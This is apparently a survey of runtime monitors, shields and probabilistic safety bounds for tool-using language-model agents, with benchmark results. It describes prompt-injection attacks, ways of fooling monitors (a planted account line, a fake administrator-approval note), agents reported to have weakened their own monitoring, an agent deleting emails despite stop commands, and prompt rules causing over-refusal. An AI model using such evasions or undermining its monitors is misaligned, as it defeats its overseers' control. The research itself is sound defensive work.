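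Li and colleagues compared several systems on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule in the documentation of the agent's tools. VIGIL detected 69 of the 72 and wrongly flagged 8 of the 80 harmless runs. AgentSpec detected 34 and wrongly flagged 12, and a language model that read the whole trace detected 48 and wrongly flagged 5. VIGIL's advantage nearly disappeared on AgentDojo, a collection of attacks in which an email or web page contains hidden instructions for the agent. These attacks can usually be identified from a single tool call, so the F1 scores were close, at 94.2 for VIGIL, 94.1 for the language model and 91.9 for AgentSpec.

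**Task success.** Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks with written policies. The table shows the results for the open model Qwen3-32B. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

| Protection | Retail, policy followed | Retail, completed | Airline, policy followed | Airline, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
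| DynaGuard, a language model as judge | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

The theorem predicts the 100% result, so the completion rates are more informative. Agent-C did much better than AgentSpec on the retail tasks and slightly worse on the airline tasks. Part of its gain over an unprotected agent comes from the scoring, which gives no credit for completing a task in violation of the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, already followed the retail policy 93% of the time, and Agent-C raised its completion rate only from 76.5% to 80.5%.

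Xiao and colleagues scored safety and success separately, on 280 customer service tasks in seven domains. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Protection | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

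Putting the rules in the prompt made the model refuse too much, especially when there were many rules. On tasks with ten or more rules, it completed 18% of what the policy allowed, while ContrAgent completed at least 77%.

The checks themselves are fast. Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec's checks take milliseconds, and ContrAgent took 0.16 milliseconds per call on AgentDojo. VIGIL added 4.4 seconds per run, but a language model spent 4.1 of those translating the written policy into logic, and the software could store and reuse that translation. Whole tasks can slow down by more than the time the checks take. In the τ-bench tests, the average task took 333 seconds without protection, 409 with AgentSpec and 480 with Agent-C, presumably in part because an agent has to try again after each rejection.

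### Do formal monitors detect more than simple rules?

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this on recorded runs rather than live agents. Its five general rules, written in a metric first-order logic, each require approval before one kind of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, or changing devices and settings.

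On AgentDojo, the rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of the 123 harmless runs. On STAC, a set of attacks that chain harmless-looking calls into a harmful result, they flagged 71.8% of 483 chains. However, these figures are weak evidence about temporal logic. An AgentDojo run contains only one user message, so the user can't approve anything later. The condition "once approved" is therefore always false, and the rule only checks whether an action is of a risky kind. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would reach the same verdicts.

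The logic starts to matter when a rule refers to data from earlier steps. For example, an agent might read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money in two separate runs. In one, the money goes to a supplier in the transaction history. In the other, it goes to an account number that appears only in an email. The calls have the same names in the same order, so checking the action type can't distinguish the runs, but a rule that flags only transfers to payees with no earlier record can. On the banking tasks, this rule reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless runs, while detection fell from 79% to 70%. That is a small sample, but across all the models in the collection, the rule removed 75 false alarms from 700 harmless banking runs and added none.

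A programmer could write the same check as ordinary code that remembers past payees. But according to Kekatos and colleagues, the logic lets them state the rule exactly, in a form any compatible monitor can run, so nobody has to write and audit new code for tracking past events in every application.

Xiao and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo runs with a stricter rule about where values come from. The rule blocks an action if its target first appeared in a tool's output and isn't among the legitimate targets for the task. The success rate of the benchmark's main attack fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, and one fewer task was completed. This is a much better tradeoff, but they took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, and a real deployment has no such list.

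Approvals are common in some settings. In τ-bench, where the user takes part throughout, 52.5% of the recorded runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes anything. Those runs include no labelled attacks, so nobody can yet use them to measure how well approval rules detect attacks.

### Combining different kinds of monitor

Temporal logic works well for rules about the order of events, but it is clumsy for inspecting the contents of a report. Ferrando built AgenticRV, which lets different kinds of monitors check the same tool call. Each monitor receives only the data it needs, and AgenticRV translates the monitors' verdicts into common terms such as "permit" and "reject".

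The test case is an agent that responds to computer incidents. A temporal monitor allows a repair only if approval came within the last six steps and a backup within the last three, and it blocks any report that the application has labelled secret. A second monitor, written as ordinary code, reads the report itself and checks its destination. Ferrando ran seven scripted sequences containing 6 unsafe and 28 safe requests:

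| Active monitors | Unsafe requests that ran | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Temporal only | 2 | 0 |
| Content only | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The temporal monitor missed a forbidden destination and a secret report with the wrong label. The content monitor missed a repair without approval and another whose approval was too old. Ferrando designed the sequences so that each monitor would miss some violations, so the table shows that combining the monitors works, but not how often an agent would need both.

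In a second test, each incident report needed approval for that same incident. When Ferrando removed the incident numbers from the temporal monitor's input, the monitor allowed a report about incident B after approval for incident A. When the monitor received only the reporting calls and not the approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports. No choice of logic could have fixed either problem, because the monitor lacked the necessary information.

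### Wrong rules, wrong facts and hidden actions

A monitor can enforce its rules perfectly and still fail if the rules are wrong or incomplete. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the written policy restricted bulk changes to a calendar. The language model that translated it dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment. Sometimes the policy itself has a gap. The documentation for a set of NVIDIA tools set no limit on retries, and an agent kept resubmitting expensive computing jobs after they failed. Wang and colleagues found that driving rules written by a language model prevented violations in only five of eight scenarios, while hand-written rules prevented them in all eight.

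The monitor must also correctly translate tool calls into facts such as "this is an approval". Kekatos and colleagues first did this by searching tool names for keywords. The keyword "ack", for "acknowledge", also occurs in "Slack", so the monitor counted unrelated calls to the messaging service as approvals. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. The corrected version still classified only 47 of 54 tool names exactly as a human did.

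An attacker can cause such errors deliberately. The payee rule accepts any account that appeared earlier in a field marked as sender or recipient. Kekatos and colleagues added one line in that format, naming the attacker's account, to each of 403 banking runs that the monitor had flagged. In 94% of them, the monitor then accepted the payment. They fixed this by accepting an account only if a lookup made by the agent had returned it. After that, the planted line never worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. The fix would not help if the attacker controlled the lookup tool.

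Some harm never appears in the tool calls. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, the policy required an agent to check an archive before deleting the original file. The agent ran a script that created the archive and deleted the original without checking the archive. VIGIL's trace contained only the call to run the script, so VIGIL missed the violation. Of the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious call. Many of these only distracted the agent or changed what it told the user.

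How much unsafe behavior a monitor can detect from tool calls also depends on its rules. On R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records, the five general rules flagged only 24% of the unsafe records, and Kekatos and colleagues concluded that most of the harm in that collection lies in the meaning of the text. ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe records, but Xiao and colleagues had derived its rules from the benchmark's own list of risks, which probably made the task easier.

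### Protecting the monitor itself

In security engineering, a *reference monitor* is a component that checks every use of a protected resource and can refuse it. The classic requirements are that it is always invoked, tamperproof, and small enough to verify.

A monitor on the payment tool is of little use if the agent also has a command line from which it can reach the bank directly. Ferrando turns the first demand into part of a theorem. Completed effects stay safe if four conditions hold:

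- Every effect passes through the monitor.
- The software handles checks and effects one at a time.
- The monitor rejects every unsafe call.
- A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, really does stop the call.

The second condition is easy to overlook. If a budget has €100 left and two payments of €60 arrive together, each passes when checked alone, but together they exceed the budget. The last condition prevents calls from going through when the monitor crashes or takes too long.

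The monitor's code, its rules and the records it reads all need protection against tampering. The planted account number, for example, changed no code. Li and colleagues treat the agent as untrusted, so they run VIGIL outside it and have a separate component record the calls. AgenticRV can limit which data a monitor receives, but Ferrando notes that it doesn't protect against malicious code running in the same process. AgentSpec can ask the model to reconsider its own action, but this is weaker still because it relies on the model that the rule is supposed to control. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them.

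The clearest advantage of formal monitors over a language model acting as judge is that researchers can verify them. Kekatos and colleagues ran the STAC test on four monitoring programs, including one whose algorithm researchers had proved correct with a proof checker, and all four flagged the same 347 chains. But such a proof covers only the step from facts to verdict, so a proved monitor that received the Slack calls labelled as approvals would have accepted them too.

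## Can the probability of harm by an agent be bounded?

A logical rule can block a tool call that is certain to violate it, but many calls have uncertain outcomes. A command may misfire, or a server may act on a request and then fail to confirm it. Baheri and Wei therefore bound the probability that an agent causes irreversible harm within a set number of tool calls. They use logs of past runs to build a shield, which is a list of permitted actions for each state. The bound holds for any controller that takes only permitted actions, so engineers can replace the language model without recomputing the bound.

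### From transcripts to probabilities

A transcript grows with every call and reply, so logs rarely contain the same one twice. The engineer replaces it with a few *predicates*, which are yes-or-no facts such as "the agent is in a protected directory" or "the agent can write files". Their values form the *abstract state*, so four predicates give at most 16 states. Each action is a type of tool call, and a special action, HALT, ends the run and hands control to a human.

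For each pair of state and action, the logs show how often each next state followed. These counts give estimated probabilities, but the estimates can be misleading. For example, if a call succeeds half the time and an agent repeats it until it works, logs that end at that first success will show an average success rate of 69%. Baheri and Wei avoid this problem by fixing a number n for each pair before looking at the logs, then using only the first n outcomes. If a pair has fewer than n, they treat its probabilities as completely unknown.

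The engineer must also list the possible outcomes of each call, though not their probabilities. The list can include impossible outcomes, which only loosen the bound, but the guarantee no longer holds if a possible outcome is missing.

To measure the error in an estimate, add up the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities of all outcomes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most β for every pair at once:

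β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2^k − 2) · R / δ ) )

Here k is the number of possible outcomes and R is the number of pairs with more than one possible outcome. If k = 2, R = 15, δ = 0.05 and n = 4,000, then (2² − 2) × 15 / 0.05 = 600, its natural logarithm is about 6.40, and β is about 0.057.

With two outcomes, raising one probability lowers the other by the same amount, so the error counts each shift twice. Each probability can therefore be wrong by at most β/2, or about 2.8 percentage points. If a call misfires in 12% of the logged cases, the *confidence set* contains every misfire rate from 9.2% to 14.8%. Halving β takes four times as many samples.

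### The worst case over controllers and probabilities

Let V_k(s) be the highest probability of harm within the next k calls from state s. (A high V is bad here, unlike in the safety value function.) V is 1 if harm has already happened and 0 after HALT. With no calls left, V is 0 in every state without harm. *Value iteration* then works backwards:

V_k(s) = max over permitted actions a, and over probabilities q in the confidence set, of Σ q(s′) · V_(k−1)(s′)

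The sum is over the possible next states s′. The software finds the worst q by moving up to β/2 of the probability from the least dangerous outcomes to the most dangerous one. It then picks the action with the highest resulting risk.

Suppose an agent may keep making a call that caused harm in 1% of the logged cases and otherwise left the state unchanged. With k, R and δ as above, the bounds are:

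| Samples | Worst-case risk per call | Bound for 10 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 3.8% | 32% |
| 40,000 | 1.9% | 17% |
| 400,000 | 1.3% | 12% |
| Exact probability known | 1.0% | 10% |

If the total risk may be at most 5%, the shield has to forbid this call however much data there is.

The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- **The Markov assumption.** Once the abstract state and the action are known, the rest of the transcript does not affect the probabilities of the next state.
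- **Irreversibility.** Once harm has happened, it counts as harm for the rest of the run.
- **Safe stop.** HALT is available in every state where no harm has happened, and it always ends the run safely.
- **Controller independence.** The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever controller chose it.

If these hold and the outcome lists are complete, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, no controller that keeps to the shield causes harm within T calls with probability greater than V_T, calculated from the starting state. (T now counts calls, not seconds.)

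The proof is by induction on the number of calls left. With no calls left, the bound is correct. Suppose it is correct for k − 1 calls. A controller may use the whole transcript and random choices to pick its next action, but its risk is an average over the permitted actions, which can't exceed the risk of the worst one. The true probabilities lie in the confidence set, so they can't give a higher risk than the worst probabilities in that set. The bound is therefore also correct for k calls.

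The bound still holds if the model is replaced, because the calculation assumes the most dangerous permitted call at every step, regardless of which calls the model makes. Adding a tool, changing the permissions or redefining harm would require a new calculation.

To find a useful shield, the software starts by permitting everything, then forbids one action at a time until the bound meets the budget. It prefers to forbid actions that reduce the risk most and that a competent agent rarely needs. A shield that permits only HALT has zero risk, so the search always ends, though not necessarily with the least restrictive shield. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the closest earlier work, does better on this point because it proves that its shield admits exactly the policies that are safe in a model with uncertain probabilities. But it gathers its data from a simulator,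 whereas Baheri and Wei use ordinary logs.

### Tests on a grid and a file system

The first test is a 7-by-7 grid with an unsafe 3-by-3 block in the middle. The agent must cross from one corner to the opposite corner within 16 moves, and each move slips with probability 0.16. Without a shield, the worst controller reaches the unsafe block almost every time. A shield built from 12,000 logged runs, with a risk budget of 10%, had a certified risk of 7.2%. Because the true probabilities are known, Baheri and Wei could calculate the exact worst-case risk, which was 0.9%. An adversarial controller caused harm in 1.0% of 40,000 runs, while a competent one and a random one caused none.

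They then repeated the whole procedure on 100 independent sets of logs at each of two sizes. The true risk stayed below the certified risk every time.

The bound is safe but loose, at about eight times the true worst case. Discarding surplus samples also makes the shield stricter. It forbade 50.5% of the state–action pairs in the grid, but would have forbidden 25.5% if it could have used every sample.

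The second test is a simulated file system. The agent has to change a file in a protected production directory, but only after getting confirmation. It can cause harm by giving itself access before confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending a message. Baheri and Wei logged 4,000 runs of a competent scripted agent that never followed either harmful sequence, and built five shields from the same logs.

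| Shield | Certified risk | Harm by an adversarial controller | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the estimates as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the logged agent | 0%, for that agent | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids pairs seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

A competent agent completed 99% of its tasks under every shield. The logs contained no harm, so the shield that treated the estimates as exact estimated the probability of harm as zero and failed. The robust shield treats a pair missing from the logs as unknown and blocks it if harm is on its list of outcomes.

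Much of the guarantee depends on the engineer's lists, according to which no sequence of permitted calls can end in harm. The certified probability of zero must come from these lists, because 4,000 samples still leave an uncertainty of a few percentage points per call.

Baheri and Wei then applied this shield to language models without rebuilding it. They tested Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each with and without random sampling. These six controllers and the scripted agent each ran 150 times. In 39 of the 150 runs, the first file contained hidden instructions to delete the production logs and email them out. The software blocked any forbidden call and asked the model again, halting after four blocked calls in a row. The table shows five of the seven controllers.

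| Controller | Unsafe, no shield | Success, no shield | Success, with shield | Blocked per 100 executed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, no sampling | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 42.0 |
| Qwen 3B, no sampling | 78.7% | 3.3% | 38.7% | 43.4 |
| Qwen 7B, no sampling | 20.7% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 6.5 |
| Qwen 7B, with sampling | 21.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% | 6.1 |

With the shield, none of the 1,050 runs ended in harm. This gives an upper bound, with 95% confidence, of 2% on each controller's rate of harm and 0.29% on the average rate. The 3-billion-parameter model also succeeded more often with the shield than without it. It tended to give itself access before asking for confirmation, and when the shield blocked that call, it went back and asked.

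These models are much weaker than current agents. The theorem covers every controller, including stronger ones, but only if the predicates and outcome lists describe everything a call can do. The agents here could only name one of six tools. An agent that can run its own scripts could cause effects that no predicate records.

### When the predicates leave something out

The Markov assumption fails if the predicates omit something that matters. Baheri and Wei checked for this by testing whether the next state still depended on the previous state, given the current state and action. They found no such dependence in any of the 160 pairs they could test on the grid, or in any of 15 in the file system. When they deleted the predicate for confirmation, 4 of 7 pairs failed the test.

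Passing the test doesn't prove the assumption, because the test covers only pairs that appear often enough in the logs and looks back only one state. For example, a server might lock an account after the fifth failed login, even though the abstract state is the same before the fourth and fifth attempts. Looking back further requires much more data. When Baheri and Wei added the previous action to the test, no pair on the grid had enough samples. An engineer who adds a predicate after a failed test also needs separate logs for the certificate, because the first logs have influenced the model.

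A Markov chain fitted to an agent's traces can pass one test and fail another. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits such chains and checks them by comparing the predicted and actual times to success, and by testing whether remembering one more state improves the fit. On 15 artificial sets of traces in which the next state depended on a state before the current one, the timing check rejected none of the chains and the memory check rejected all of them. The tests used synthetic or controlled traces, so they don't show whether real agents' traces are Markov.

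If some dependence on history remains, the engineer can pay for it with a larger bound. Suppose hidden history changes the probabilities for any state and action by at most η, measured in the same way as β. The engineer widens every confidence set from β to β + η. The worst case can then move another η/2 of the probability from the safest outcome to the most dangerous one. Since every risk lies between 0 and 1, this adds at most η/2 to the risk of one call. The increase also carries over from the calls that follow. If g_k is the total increase for k calls, then

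g_k ≤ g_(k−1) + η/2, with g_0 = 0,

so the surcharge for T calls is at most Tη/2.

For ten calls, η = 0.01 adds 5 percentage points, which was the file system's entire risk budget. The test can't confirm an η that small. On the grid, the largest difference it measured was 0.14, which over 16 moves would add 112 percentage points and make the bound meaningless. Random noise alone could produce a difference of that size, so it isn't evidence of hidden history. But because of that noise, the test could also miss a real dependence large enough to make the bound meaningless.

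### Predicting what the agent will do

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also reduces traces to predicates and counts what follows each state, but leaves out the actions. The result is a *Markov chain*, which gives the probability of each next state for every current state. These probabilities combine how the agent tends to act with how the environment responds. In the paper's example, a household agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of those cases, so the chain gives that transition a probability of 17%.

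At each step, the software calculates the probability that the run will stay safe from the current state. If this falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Wang, Wei and colleagues tested both responses on a simulated household agent that used GPT-4o-mini:

| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
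| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe runs but also most of the work. The warning led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping at θ = 0.5, but it depends on the agent responding to it.

ProbGuard also predicted violations by a simulated self-driving car, whose controller was not a language model. In all seven scenarios, it gave a warning before the car broke a traffic law or crashed. The usefulness of those warnings depended on the threshold:

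| θ | Average warning time, by scenario | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.8 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.0 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.8 to 38.7 s | 100% |

The 38.7-second warning came from a setting that raised an alarm on every safe drive. At θ = 0.3 there were no false alarms, but in one scenario the monitor gave only 0.01 seconds of warning. A check takes about 0.1 seconds, so that was too late to help.

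ProbGuard predicts risk from an agent's recorded behaviour, whereas Baheri and Wei's bound covers the worst controller the shield allows. Suppose an agent in a certain state deleted a database in 1% of its recorded runs. ProbGuard would predict a 1% risk. Baheri and Wei's bound would be 100% unless the shield forbade the deletion, because the worst controller would always choose it. ProbGuard's prediction can let a normally careful agent keep working, but it may be badly wrong after the model changes or an attack alters the agent's behaviour.

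The prediction was also based on little data, since Wang, Wei and colleagues learned each chain from 30 traces. To be 95% confident that the predicted probability was within 10 percentage points of the true one, they would have needed 185 to 1,016 traces for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks. Even then, the guarantee would not cover errors caused by missing predicates.

Intervening can make a prediction wrong because it changes what the agent does next. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that two agents can leave identical logs when nobody interferes, yet after a block one gives up and the other proposes another forbidden action. So logs from unmonitored runs aren't always enough to predict how much intervention an agent will need. Baheri and Wei's bound avoids this problem because it allows for any permitted action after a block.

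In 389 pairs of runs with and without a filter based on a 7-billion-parameter judge, Ray found 29 attacks that succeeded only without the filter and 22 that succeeded only with it. With a stricter 3-billion-parameter judge, the numbers were 34 and 5. In a larger test, that judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs. But it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task success fell from 25% to 18%.

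Ray also examines a bound that uses conformal prediction to set the threshold of a language model that judges each call. This needs no Markov model but requires examples of violations that resemble future ones. With a 5% limit on missed violations, all 23 judges blocked everything, because only half of the 35 violating examples were used for calibration and a 5% limit requires at least 19. With a 10% limit, one judge missed 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the harmless requests. Attackers can also influence what a judge reads. Adding a 16-token note about an administrator's approval increased the rate of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

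### Training a monitor together with its backup

Pandya and colleagues look for a better response than blocking. Their system, ReGuard, trains a monitor and a backup controller together in a simulator. A language model with one billion parameters reads a text description of the situation and learns to estimate the safety value function for each possible action. This function gives the highest minimum safety margin that can still be achieved after the action. The monitor raises an alarm when an action's estimate is negative, and the backup controller chooses the action with the highest estimate.

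The training signal is an outcome in the simulated world, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. In the main test, a car moves at constant speed past two obstacles, and the controller reads a description of the scene and chooses left, right or straight ahead. The table shows how each system did when it drove the car by itself.

| Controller | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
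| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came fairly close to the controller that knew the exact positions. Newer general-purpose models might do better than the two in the table, which had no training for this task.

ReGuard's monitor was less reliable than its driving. It approved 99% of the actions from which its backup could recover but flagged only 56% of those from which the backup failed, so it overestimated what the backup could do. A Simplex design would allow an action only with proof that the backup could recover from it. ReGuard has only a learned estimate, and Pandya and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee.

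Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard as a safety filter for three other language models. It produced more successful runs than a monitor that looked one step ahead and stopped the simulation when it expected a crash. That monitor had the lowest failure rate, but they say it "cheats", since a real car is still on the road when its controller refuses to act. Giving the monitor a good backup didn't help much, because its alarms often came too late for recovery.

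In another test, ReGuard advised a simulated human driver, played by a language model, and reduced the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the driver listened only to urgent advice, the rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. However, ReGuard's prompt included the safe action, so this test measured how well it could persuade the driver, not whether it could find the safe action. In a shopping task with a $50 budget, ReGuard kept 7 of 8 carts within the limit, compared with 5 of 8 for the model it was trained from.

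All of this depends on a simulator that shows the consequences of mistakes. Collisions are easy to simulate, but a customer's or company's reaction to an email is not. ReGuard also learns one fixed definition of safety, so a different budget rule or a new kind of harm may require more training. Training took 66 hours on one graphics card for driving and 150 hours for shopping.

### Is halting always safe?

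The driving test contradicts the safe-stop assumption, and so does ProbGuard's household example, where the stove stays on if the monitor stops the agent after it has left the kitchen.

Refusal is a more natural fallback for text than for actions. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that when the harm lies in the answer itself, withholding the answer prevents it. But refusing to act can leave the user stranded, and it is often safer to do the task within strict limits. Ray treats blocking as a safe default, but only with respect to the agent's external effects. His theorem on logical rules does not cover delays or any effect the block has on later proposals.

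A command to halt may also fail. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an alignment director at Meta whose agent began deleting her emails. The stop commands she sent from her phone didn't work, and the agent had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the process. In another case, an Australian telecommunications company's agent kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the software did not call back the technicians already on their way.

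Even a successful halt can leave a task half finished. *Planarian* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has changed both a local report and a remote database. Restoring only the report leaves the two inconsistent. Retrying a call whose outcome is unknown is also risky. If a payment request times out, the payment may still have gone through, so trying again could pay twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends checking with the service before retrying, and warns that an action meant to offset an earlier one can itself fail.

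An engineer could include such cases in the certificate by treating HALT as an action with its own possible outcomes. Suppose an agent moves money by withdrawing it from one account and then depositing it in another, and stopping between the two calls counts as harm. The shield must then forbid HALT while the money is in transit, and a backup must complete the deposit. If each attempt at the deposit fails independently with probability 12%, all three of three attempts fail with probability about 0.17%. The shield would permit the withdrawal only if this probability is within the risk budget.

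Some harm has to be repaired after it happens. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats this as a planning problem in which the agent looks for a sequence of actions from the harmful state to a safe one. It assumes that a separate classifier has already detected the harm. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, covers 435 works. Only 27 of them offer any way to roll back changes, and none reports how often recovery from corrupted data succeeds or what resources it requires.
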